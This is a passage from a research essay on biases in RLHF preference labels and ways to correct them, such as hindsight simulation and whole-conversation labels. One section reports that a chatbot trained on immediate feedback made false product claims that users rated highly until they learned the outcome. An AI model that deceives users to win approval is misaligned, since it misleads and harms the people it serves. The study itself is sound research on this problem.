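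High hourly pay is also a weaker incentive than the Nairobi bonus, because a reviewer earns $50 an hour whether or not a particular score is right. Most preference labels have no known correct answer, so a company can't easily pay for accuracy. It can pay for agreement with an auditor, but that would reward annotators for sharing the auditor's expectations. Even where correct answers exist, bonuses may not be enough. Participants in Sawa and colleagues' study could earn money for accurately repeating their earlier choices, but still misremembered them.

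### Professionals judging one case after another

Professional interviewers have far more practice than students in an experiment, and their scores affect people's careers. Simonsohn and Gino (2013), in *Daily Horizons*, analysed 9,323 interviews with applicants to an American business school. The 31 interviewers each saw an average of 4.5 applicants on the days they worked and scored each one from 1 to 5.

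For each additional point in an interviewer's average score so far that day, the next applicant's score was about 0.1 points lower. A typical difference between days, 0.75 points, therefore lowered the next applicant's score by about 0.075 points. That is small, though an applicant would have needed about 30 more points on the GMAT admissions test to make up for it. In separate analyses of the 18 interviewers with enough data, the estimate was negative for 17, and significantly so for eight.

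Simonsohn and Gino attribute this to narrow bracketing. Interviewers expect a certain mix of good and bad applicants over the year, and try to produce roughly the same mix every day. An interviewer who has praised three people by lunchtime becomes reluctant to praise a fourth. Interviewers may believe that a weaker applicant is due, or may find it easier to keep track of one day than a whole year. They may also worry that a run of high scores will make their superiors suspicious. If so, auditing could make this bias worse, because an annotator who thinks an auditor will query seven top scores in a row has a reason to lower one of them.

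Another explanation is a contrast effect, in which applicants simply look worse after a strong one. Simonsohn and Gino argue against this because interviewers also scored specific qualities, such as communication skills, and earlier scores for these qualities had no significant effect on later ones. However, their estimate of that effect is too imprecise to support the argument strongly. For the average of the five specific scores, it was −0.051, with a rough 95% interval from −0.13 to 0.03. That interval includes −0.088, their estimate for the overall score with all controls, so the two effects could be equally large.

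Earlier scores had more influence as the day went on, possibly because interviewers cared more about balancing their scores as they ran out of chances to do so. That would be a kind of expected-length effect, because the same sequence of scores would affect the next score differently depending on how many interviews remained. But later interviews also follow more scores, so a streak may be more noticeable by then. A better test would compare the fourth interview on days with four interviews to the fourth on days with seven. If expected length matters, earlier scores should influence the fourth interview more when it is the last.

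Simonsohn got the interview data through Gino, and other researchers have challenged the data in some of her other papers. In a statement on Many Co-Authors (2023), a site where Gino's co-authors documented the sources of their joint work, Simonsohn said that he had found no sign of tampering in the files and didn't plan to retract the paper, but that the admissions office no longer had the original records to compare them with.

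Other professionals show a similar pattern in yes-or-no decisions. *Decision-Making under the Gambler's Fallacy*, by Chen, Moskowitz and Shue, found that asylum judges, loan officers and baseball umpires calling balls and strikes all tended to avoid making the same decision twice in a row, even though the merits of one case had no bearing on the next. This bias was stronger after longer streaks, and when successive cases were similar or close together in time. PBS describes it as slight in *How gambler's fallacy affects your decision making*.

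Chen, Moskowitz and Shue think the gambler's fallacy explains this best. People underestimate how often streaks occur by chance, so a judge who has just seen two deserving asylum seekers may expect the next case to be weak. They were less convinced by explanations based on quotas, learning or a wish to treat both sides fairly, but couldn't entirely rule out contrast effects.

Their results also suggest that some conditions of paid work reduce the bias, which was weaker among more experienced people and when incentives for accuracy were stronger. This seems to conflict with the Nairobi results, but expecting a streak to end may be more like the bat-and-ball question than the card problems, in that it's a tempting mistake people can avoid once they stop to think.

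These findings may not apply to conversations, because interviewers and judges see separate cases, while the responses in a conversation are connected. An annotator may have good reason to score turn five differently because of turn four. On the other hand, successive turns are very similar and close together, and the judges, loan officers and umpires were most affected when their cases were too. If annotators try to balance their scores, the effect should appear mainly when they score every turn. It should be weaker when they choose between two responses to the same message, because a run of high scores gives them no particular reason to favour either one.

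### Crowdworkers and the previous item

Crowdworkers have shown sequence effects while doing the sort of labelling that researchers use to train and test language software. Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn (2017), in *Sequence Effects in Crowdsourced Annotations*, reanalysed existing labels to see whether a worker's answer depended on their answer to the previous item. They fitted

current label = β₀ + β₁ × previous label + β₂ × reference label

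The reference label was an expert's answer or, for translations, the average of at least 15 workers. If workers judge each item only on its merits, β₁ should be zero. A negative value means they tend to switch labels, and a positive value means they tend to repeat them. The analysis of yes-or-no tasks used the logistic version of this equation.

The direction depended on the task:

| Task | β₁ for workers who did the task well | Tendency |
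|---|---|---|
| Does one sentence follow from another? | −0.169 | Switch |
| Which of two events came first? | −0.567 | Switch |
| How strong is each emotion in a headline? | −0.01 | None detectable |
| How accurate is a translation, from 0 to 100? | 0.030 | Repeat |

The largest effect, a coefficient of −0.567, was considerable. It would reduce a worker's chance of repeating the answer they had just given about a pair of events from 50% to about 36%. The translation effect was tiny by comparison. In the emotion task, workers rated six other things before returning to the same emotion, which may have interrupted any influence of the previous score. There was also too little data to detect a small effect in that task.

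Mathur and colleagues can't tell whether the gambler's fallacy or contrast caused the switching. Repetition suggests that workers anchored on their last score and adjusted too little. Similar workers on the same kind of platform showed opposite effects when the question and scale changed, so a laboratory effect may not keep its direction in a new task.

Practice reduced the bias but didn't remove it. Among workers who passed the quality checks, the bias (β₁) fell from 0.044 in the first third of each 100-translation batch to 0.032 in the second and 0.015 in the last. Mathur and colleagues think workers were still learning to use the scale at first. Workers who failed the checks had a much stronger bias, and it didn't decline. Screening therefore helps with this bias, but not with shared expectations that auditors may overlook.

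Averaging more workers' scores reduced the order effect by only about a third. With one score per translation, translations that followed a good one scored 0.18 standard deviations higher than those that followed a bad one. With 15 scores per translation, the difference was still 0.12, because all the workers had seen the items in the same order. Mathur and colleagues recommend giving each worker a different random order so that the errors cancel out.

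A developer can't shuffle the turns within a conversation, because annotators have to read them in order. Any influence of one turn on the next will therefore affect all the annotators in the same way. The developer can and should shuffle the order of whole conversations, since Beck, Eckman and colleagues, in *Order Effects in Annotation Tasks*, also found that judgements changed with the order of the items. But shuffling conversations wouldn't remove an expectation about length that all the annotators share, so the developer would have to vary the expectation itself.

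### Tired and distressed annotators

None of these studies measured how annotators felt. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, which sets out how distress might distort labels, treats an annotator's attention, emotions and self-control as a state that can change during the work. If s is the annotator's state, the labels contain an average over states:

P(A preferred to B) = average over s of P(A preferred to B in state s)

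Suppose rested annotators prefer A 60% of the time and exhausted ones prefer it 45% of the time. If a quarter of the labels come from exhausted annotators, A is preferred in about 56% of labels overall. If more than two-thirds do, most labels favour B. This can happen even if the annotators don't influence one another. If they are also exhausted at the same times, their labels contain less information than the same number of independent labels would.

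The framework is a plan for testing this idea. It makes five predictions and specifies how large the effects should be in a first audit, but it doesn't report that any of the predictions came true. Some of the tests need data that only companies have. Outsiders usually get the prompts, responses and labels, often with timestamps, but not how long the labeller had been working, when they last took a break or what they had read before.

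Distress could enter preference labels in two ways. Workers might carry it over from another job, such as moderating violent material for the same contractor, or the conversations they are comparing might be upsetting. The second seems possible in Project Lily, where people read private conversations that may include users' personal troubles. But most public evidence of psychological strain comes from content moderation and safety labelling, so the effect of such strain on ordinary preference labels is unknown.

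Expecting a long conversation would plausibly affect tired annotators more than rested ones. It could also affect them less, because an exhausted annotator may stop thinking about anything beyond the response on the screen. A company could test this by recording the time since each annotator's last break and checking whether announcing a conversation's length has a different effect late in a shift.

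### A field test

A labelling company could settle much of this by mixing test conversations into its normal queue and randomly varying their announced length. Each would have a header listing the language, the topic and the number of turns. As in the announcement experiment described earlier, annotators would judge the same opening turns whether the header listed 5 turns or 20.

In ordinary work, the company can change the header from one conversation to the next instead of keeping each annotator in one group, so it can compare the same annotator's labels under different headers. Conversations in the queue already vary in length, so different numbers in the header shouldn't make annotators suspicious.

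The pay, time limits and guidelines should stay as they are throughout the test, since the aim is to measure the effect under those conditions. If the company must change the guidelines partway through, it can compare labels within each version. Auditors shouldn't see the header, because it could influence them too. The company should also keep the test labels out of training.

A company that only has real conversations can't choose their lengths, but it could show annotators the true number of turns in a random half of the tasks and hide it in the rest. This would show how learning that a conversation is long or short affects their labels. It would be less informative about length itself, since long and short conversations also differ in other ways.

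The laboratory sample should judge the same conversations as the paid annotators, with the same headers and question. Matching people on age, country and education would help, but contractors may also have been selected for skills that an online panel lacks. A better comparison would randomly assign half of the annotators willing to do either task to a separate research study, with a flat payment and no audits or time limits. Both halves would contain the same kind of people, so a difference between them would come from the setting. A third sample from Prolific would show how much the results depend on who is judging.

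The main quantity is the difference between the two effects:

difference = (P_work,20 − P_work,5) − (P_lab,20 − P_lab,5)

Here P is the share of annotators who prefer response A, which answers directly, and the subscripts give the setting and the announced length. If P falls by five percentage points in the laboratory when the header changes from 5 turns to 20, but by only two at work, the difference is +3.

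Measuring this difference takes more people than measuring either effect alone. Under the same assumptions as before (80% power and an intraclass correlation of 0.05), the company would need about 300 annotators in each setting, making 20 judgements each, to detect a difference of five points. To detect 2.5 points, it would need about 1,200 in each. These figures hold only if the effect is the same for every annotator and in every conversation, so the real numbers would be higher. They are still feasible for a large company, since IBTimes Australia mentions OpenAI projects with more than 10,000 contractors.

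If the effect is smaller at work, the company could add working conditions to the laboratory version one at a time. Some participants would get the full guidelines, others a 10-minute limit, and others a warning that someone will audit their labels. The condition that brings the laboratory effect closest to the workplace effect is the most likely explanation for the difference.

Practice is harder to add to a short study, but the company can follow new contractors from their first day. If the header changes their labels in the first week but not by the eighth, they may have learned to ignore it and rely on the length they have come to expect. The company should then ask them what length they expect and compare it with the length of its users' conversations.

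## What biased labels do to a trained model, and how they can be corrected

If a field test shows that announcing a long conversation shifts paid annotators' labels, collecting more labels would not fix the problem, because more labels only help with errors that point in different directions.

In a hypothetical pair, response A, the direct answer, is truly better than response B, the clarifying question, by 0.4 in log-odds. Annotators who give the target judgement prefer A 60% of the time. Announcing 20 turns shifts judgement by −0.5, which changes the difference to −0.1 and lowers A's share to 47.5%. If half of the labels are collected with the announcement and half without, A wins about 53.7% of them, and the reward model learns a difference of about 0.15 instead of 0.4.

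Collecting more labels makes the estimate more precise but doesn't correct the bias. With 100 labels, the 95% interval for A's share runs from about 44% to 63%, which includes the true 60%. With 10,000 labels, the interval narrows to between 52.7% and 54.7% and no longer includes the true share.

If the announcement instead moved half of the annotators by −0.5 and the other half by +0.5, A would win 59.3% of the labels, and the fitted difference would be 0.38. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* points out that effects centred on the target judgement behave much like random noise.

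A fitted difference of 0.15 still ranks A first. The ranking reverses if more than about 80% of the labels come with the announcement, or if A's true lead is small enough. For example, with a true lead of 0.2 and the same half-and-half mixture, A would win 48.8% of the labels.

Training can magnify these differences. If training reaches its optimum, the odds of the model writing A instead of B equal the starting odds multiplied by exp(reward difference / penalty weight), where the penalty is for moving away from the starting model. With even starting odds and a penalty weight of 0.1, the model ends up writing A 98% of the time with the true reward difference and 82% of the time with the pooled one. If every label came with the announcement, it would write A only 27% of the time.

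*Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) proves that when conditions affect the labels but aren't given to the reward model, the fitted scores rank responses by Borda count, which is roughly how often each response beats the alternatives across all the conditions combined. Announced length would be one such condition. More labels would therefore give a more accurate estimate of how often each response wins across the mix of announcements the developer happened to use, but the resulting ranking may not match the ranking under any single announcement.

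The error could also spread to conversations that nobody labelled. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) reports that models of human preference rely too much on superficial features such as length, structure and style. If annotators favour clarifying questions because of an announcement, a reward model that never sees the announcement could plausibly learn to favour such questions in all conversations.

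### Correcting a series of scores

Wang and Pananjady (2022), in *Modeling and Correcting Bias in Sequential Evaluation*, propose a correction for people who score items one at a time and can't go back. They assume that people judge each item against the ones they have already seen:

score of item t = r_t / (t + 1) + random error

Here r_t is the item's rank among the first t items, where 1 is the worst. The first item scores 1/2 however good it is, because there is nothing to compare it with. The second scores 1/3 if it is worse than the first and 2/3 if it is better.

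Suppose five responses have true ranks of 1, 3, 4, 5 and 2, with 5 the best. Without random error, their scores are 0.50, 0.67, 0.75, 0.80 and 0.33, so the last response scores below the first even though it is better. The correction rebuilds the ranking one response at a time, inserting each at the rank that best fits its score. At position five, a score of 0.33 (2/6) corresponds to second from the bottom, so the last response goes there, above the first. Without random error, this method always recovers the true order.

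People make the mistake that the model predicts. Wang and Pananjady asked 50 online workers to judge the sizes of five circles in this order, and 40 failed to score the last circle above the first. Those 40 included 16 of the 25 workers who remembered that the last circle was larger.

But the correction can go too far. When 240 workers saw five circles in every possible order, the raw scores usually gave a better ranking than the corrected ones, probably because workers already had some idea of how large a circle on a screen could be. Wang and Pananjady allow for such knowledge by adding n₀ imaginary earlier items, which changes the formula to r_t / (n₀ + t + 1). A larger n₀ makes the correction smaller. With a suitable n₀, the corrected ranking beat the raw one in an experiment with ten circles. Wang and Pananjady could tell which values of n₀ worked because they knew the circles' true sizes,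 but a developer wouldn't know the true quality of chatbot responses. They recommend using the corrected ranking as extra information, not as a replacement for the scores.

A more basic limitation is that the method ignores expected length. Wang and Pananjady prove that if every order is equally likely, r_t / (t + 1) is the most accurate score, whether or not the evaluator knows how many items there will be. Their model therefore corrects for an item's position but has no term for the announced total. It would not correct for an annotator who avoids extreme scores at turn 2 because 18 more turns are coming. The method also ranks turns within a conversation, whereas training a reward model mainly requires comparisons between two responses to the same message.

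### Giving suspect labels less weight

Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, correct comparisons instead of scores. They use a version of the Bradley-Terry model with a rationality parameter, β:

P(A preferred to B) = logistic(β(r_A − r_B))

With β = 1, this is the usual model. As β approaches 0, the choice becomes a coin toss however different the responses are, so the label has almost no influence on the fitted rewards. Developers normally use the same β for every label. Changing that shared value only rescales the rewards, so it can't correct a bias. Horter and colleagues instead give each label its own value:

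β = logistic(k(θ − D))

A language model acting as a judge estimates D, the probability that a cognitive bias influenced the annotator's choice. The threshold θ is the value of D at which β falls to one half, and k controls how sharply it falls. For example, with θ = 0.5 and k = 10, β is 0.98 for a label with D = 0.1 and 0.02 for a label with D = 0.9.

The main test used about 29,000 multiple-choice cases designed to reveal 29 cognitive biases. Each case paired a sound answer with one that a biased person might choose, and simulated annotators preferred the biased answer three times in four. Before training, the language model chose the sound answer 42.4% of the time. Training with a fixed β reduced this rate to about 2%, because the model learned to choose the biased answer that most labels marked as better. Training with a separate β for each label raised it to 67.6%.

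These gains depended on how accurately the judge identified the biased answer. The improvement over a fixed β was more than 80 percentage points for the 21 biases where the judge was right more than 85% of the time, but at most one point for the four where it was right less than 55% of the time. The judge also consistently picked the wrong answer for some biases, so Horter and colleagues used 20 examples of each bias with known answers to find these cases and reverse its choices.

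A judge that is wrong about expected length could do more harm than the original bias, because D depends on which response the annotator chose. In the pooled example, suppose the judge gives D = 0.1 to every choice of A and D = 0.9 to every choice of B. A's fitted lead would rise from 0.15 to over 4, more than ten times its true value. If the judge swapped the two values, B would get a lead almost as large, so the result would in effect depend on the judge instead of the annotators.

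Horter and colleagues added random errors to the judge's estimates, and the weights still did slightly more good than harm when the judge was right only 57% of the time. But a judge that shares the annotators' mistaken expectation would make errors in one direction. The text also wouldn't show the judge whether an annotator chose a clarifying question because of a misleading announcement or because the question was a good idea. Horter and colleagues acknowledge that letting a language model overrule people's stated preferences risks being paternalistic. They defend the practice because psychologists have thoroughly documented the biases involved, but the bias from expected length hasn't been thoroughly documented.

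### Showing evaluators the consequences

A person who rates a response immediately often has to predict how useful it will be, and the response can distort that prediction. For example, a customer may be delighted with a shopping assistant that falsely describes a television as 8K, and discover the error only when the television arrives. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) address this in *RLHS* (reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation) by simulating the consequences of a conversation and showing them to evaluators before asking for feedback.

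They distinguish two estimates of U, the total benefit to the user from what happens after the conversation:

foresight value = average U, given what the person believes after the conversation

hindsight value = average U, given outcomes simulated independently of what the chatbot said

A chatbot can raise the foresight value by making false promises, but not the hindsight value, because the simulation doesn't treat the chatbot's claims as facts.

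Liang and colleagues trained chatbots to advise customers who were choosing among three products. A larger language model played the customers and supplied the preference labels, either right after the purchase decision or after learning whether the product met the customer's requirement. The team then tested two of the chatbots on 200 Prolific participants, randomly assigning 100 to each.

Participants had a requirement, such as 8K resolution, and could ask about that feature and the price before deciding whether to buy. They rated the service from 1 to 5. Buyers then found out whether the product met the requirement and could return it, and all participants gave a second rating.

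| Measure | Chatbot trained on immediate labels | Chatbot trained on hindsight labels |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

True utility was 0 for buying nothing and −1 for buying an unsuitable product. For a suitable product, it was the price of the cheapest suitable option divided by the price paid, so someone who paid $500 when $400 would have been enough scored 0.8.

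People gave the two chatbots nearly the same immediate ratings, although one served them much worse. This is good evidence that immediate judgements can miss serious faults, at least when users can't check what a chatbot tells them. It is weaker evidence about hindsight labels from human annotators, because a language model supplied all the training labels.

The method could introduce outcome bias, but the risk was small here because the chatbot had the product details, so a bad outcome usually resulted from a false or incomplete answer rather than bad luck. When luck matters, an evaluator who sees one simulated outcome may blame sound advice for an unlucky result. Some of these errors cancel out over many simulations. If sound advice works 70% of the time and poor advice 50%, only the sound advice will work in 35% of pairs of simulations, and only the poor advice in 15%.

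Rare disasters are harder to deal with. Suppose risky advice gains the user 1 unit nine times in ten and loses 20 units the tenth time, while safe advice neither gains nor loses anything. The risky advice loses 1.1 units on average, yet evaluators who see one outcome per comparison would prefer it 90% of the time. Showing them a set of simulated outcomes and the average would be safer.

In a long conversation, the developer must also decide how many turns to simulate, and that choice builds an expected length into the labels. A simulated user who patiently answers every clarifying question would make the questions look better than they are. Zhang and colleagues' double-turn labels simulate only one more exchange. These labels improved the questions that models asked and made models 3% more accurate at deciding whether to ask one.

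### One label for a whole conversation

Developers can avoid labelling turn 2 separately by asking raters which of two complete conversations is better. Shani, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) developed this approach in *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback*, when most preference training treated each turn as a separate problem. They argue that labels for intermediate turns could lead to "destructive biases" because raters can't yet see what a clarifying question will lead to, which is much the same reason Zhang and colleagues give.

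Training still has to work out which responses to encourage. Leaving out the penalty, Shani and colleagues define the value of response a in state s as

Q(s, a) = P(the finished conversation is preferred to one from a comparison model)

If conversations win 58% of comparisons after the model asks a clarifying question and 50% after it answers directly, training makes the model more likely to ask the question. A second model learns to estimate these win rates from many conversations.

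Shani and colleagues trained small language models to teach a topic to another model, using preferences supplied by Google's Gemini Ultra. They trained some teachers on preferences between whole conversations and others on preferences between two responses at a single turn, with instructions to consider the effect on the whole conversation. Gemini preferred the teacher trained on whole conversations 55% of the time when the models had 770 million parameters and 82% when they had 3 billion.

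Shani and colleagues also tried continuing the conversation from both responses and preferring the response whose conversation ended better. A smaller judging model rated teachers trained on these labels no better than teachers trained without looking ahead. Shani and colleagues suggest that such labels go out of date during training, because the teacher changes and would no longer continue the conversation in the same way. A language model labelled the conversations, so the experiments don't show how well this training method works with human preferences.

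A whole-conversation label contains less information about any one turn than a label on that turn alone. Suppose response A at turn 2 adds 0.4 to the log-odds that labelers prefer its conversation, but the other turns add random differences between the two conversations, with a standard deviation of 2. Labelers would then prefer A's conversation about 56% of the time instead of 60%, and detecting A's advantage would take roughly two and a half times as many labels.

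Later work has tried to recover the missing detail. Many developers now use a simpler method that runs several conversations from the same request, scores each one at the end as R, and gives every turn in a conversation the same credit:

credit = (R − average R) / standard deviation of R

If two of four conversations succeed, every turn in those two gets a credit of +1, including a mistake at turn 3 that the model repaired at turn 5. If all four succeed, every turn gets 0 and the model learns nothing from them. *Towards Better Agents for Multi-Turn User Interaction* (2026) calls this signal "temporally flat" and adds credit based on the user's next message.

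Conversations that start from the same request can also be in very different states by turn 9. *RTPO* (2026) explains that their final scores therefore combine what a response contributed with the situation it was in. A poor response in a conversation that was already going well may get more credit than an excellent one in a conversation that was failing. Developers could compare alternatives from the same state, but *MICA* (2026) points out that the number of conversations would grow exponentially with the number of turns. Two alternatives at each of ten turns would require 1,024 conversations.

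*MICA*, which trains models for emotional support, instead combines a reward for each turn with an estimate of what follows. *EIBench* (2026) bases its reward for each turn on changes in a simulated user's emotions and relationship with the model. Both methods reintroduce judgements of single turns, so a systematic error in them could again affect training.

When annotators read two complete conversations, an announced length should have little effect, since they can see how long each one was. But the peak-end rule can still apply in full, and annotators may prefer a conversation simply because it is shorter or longer.

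### Cheap changes to the task

Some changes to the labelling task cost far less than a new training method. None of them has a published test as a remedy for expected-length effects, although related experiments give some idea of what they might do:

| Change | What it should help with | What it leaves | Closest test |
|---|---|---|---|
| State the same length to everyone | Different expectations among annotators | A shared mistake, if the length is wrong | Dandekar and colleagues changed beliefs about a self-driving car, and preferences changed |
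| Hide the length from everyone | Anchoring on the number | Annotators' own guesses | None |
| Collect immediate judgements | Outcome bias and faulty memory | Benefits that arrive later | Liang and colleagues' participants changed their ratings after learning the outcome |
| Keep earlier turns visible | Forgetting | Time pressure, since there is more to read | Siro and colleagues showed workers more or less of a dialogue, and many labels changed |
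| Record labelling conditions | Effects hidden in pooled labels | The choice of which condition to trust | None for conversation length |

Telling every annotator the same conversation length could make a bias harder to notice. If all annotators read "20 turns", A wins 47.5% of the labels in every batch, and developers see no sign of a problem in the data. Developers who want annotators to judge the choice should therefore describe how long real conversations last and how much their length varies. Developers who want the response judged on its own could ask about immediate outcomes, though this wording had a small effect in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*.

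Hiding the conversation's length from annotators is better when the developer doesn't know how long users will stay. Asking a sample of annotators how long they expected the conversation to be would show how much their guesses vary.

Judging each response immediately prevents later turns from influencing the label, but it also excludes what annotators could have learned from those turns. A developer who has the budget for some extra labels should collect an immediate judgement for every response and a retrospective one for a random sample, and keep both.

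Recording labelling conditions probably gives the most benefit for the effort, especially if the developer also varies them at random. In the pooled example, suppose there are 1,000 labels with the announcement and 1,000 without. Analysing the two sets separately recovers A's lead of 0.4 and a shift of −0.5, with a 95% interval for the shift of about −0.68 to −0.32. If the developer had instead announced 20 turns only for difficult conversations, the estimated shift would mix the effects of the announcement and the difficulty.

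A developer won't usually have 2,000 labels for one pair of responses, but can estimate the shift across many pairs. The developer could train the reward model with the announced length as an extra input, then set that input to a chosen length when scoring responses. This would work only if the reward model learned how the announcement affects labels for different kinds of response, such as direct answers and clarifying questions.

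The record for each label should include the announced length of the conversation, which turns were on the screen, whether the annotator had seen later turns, the version of the guidelines, the pay scheme and the label's position in the session. Labelling software already has most of this information, but a developer who doesn't save it with the label may be unable to reconstruct it later.
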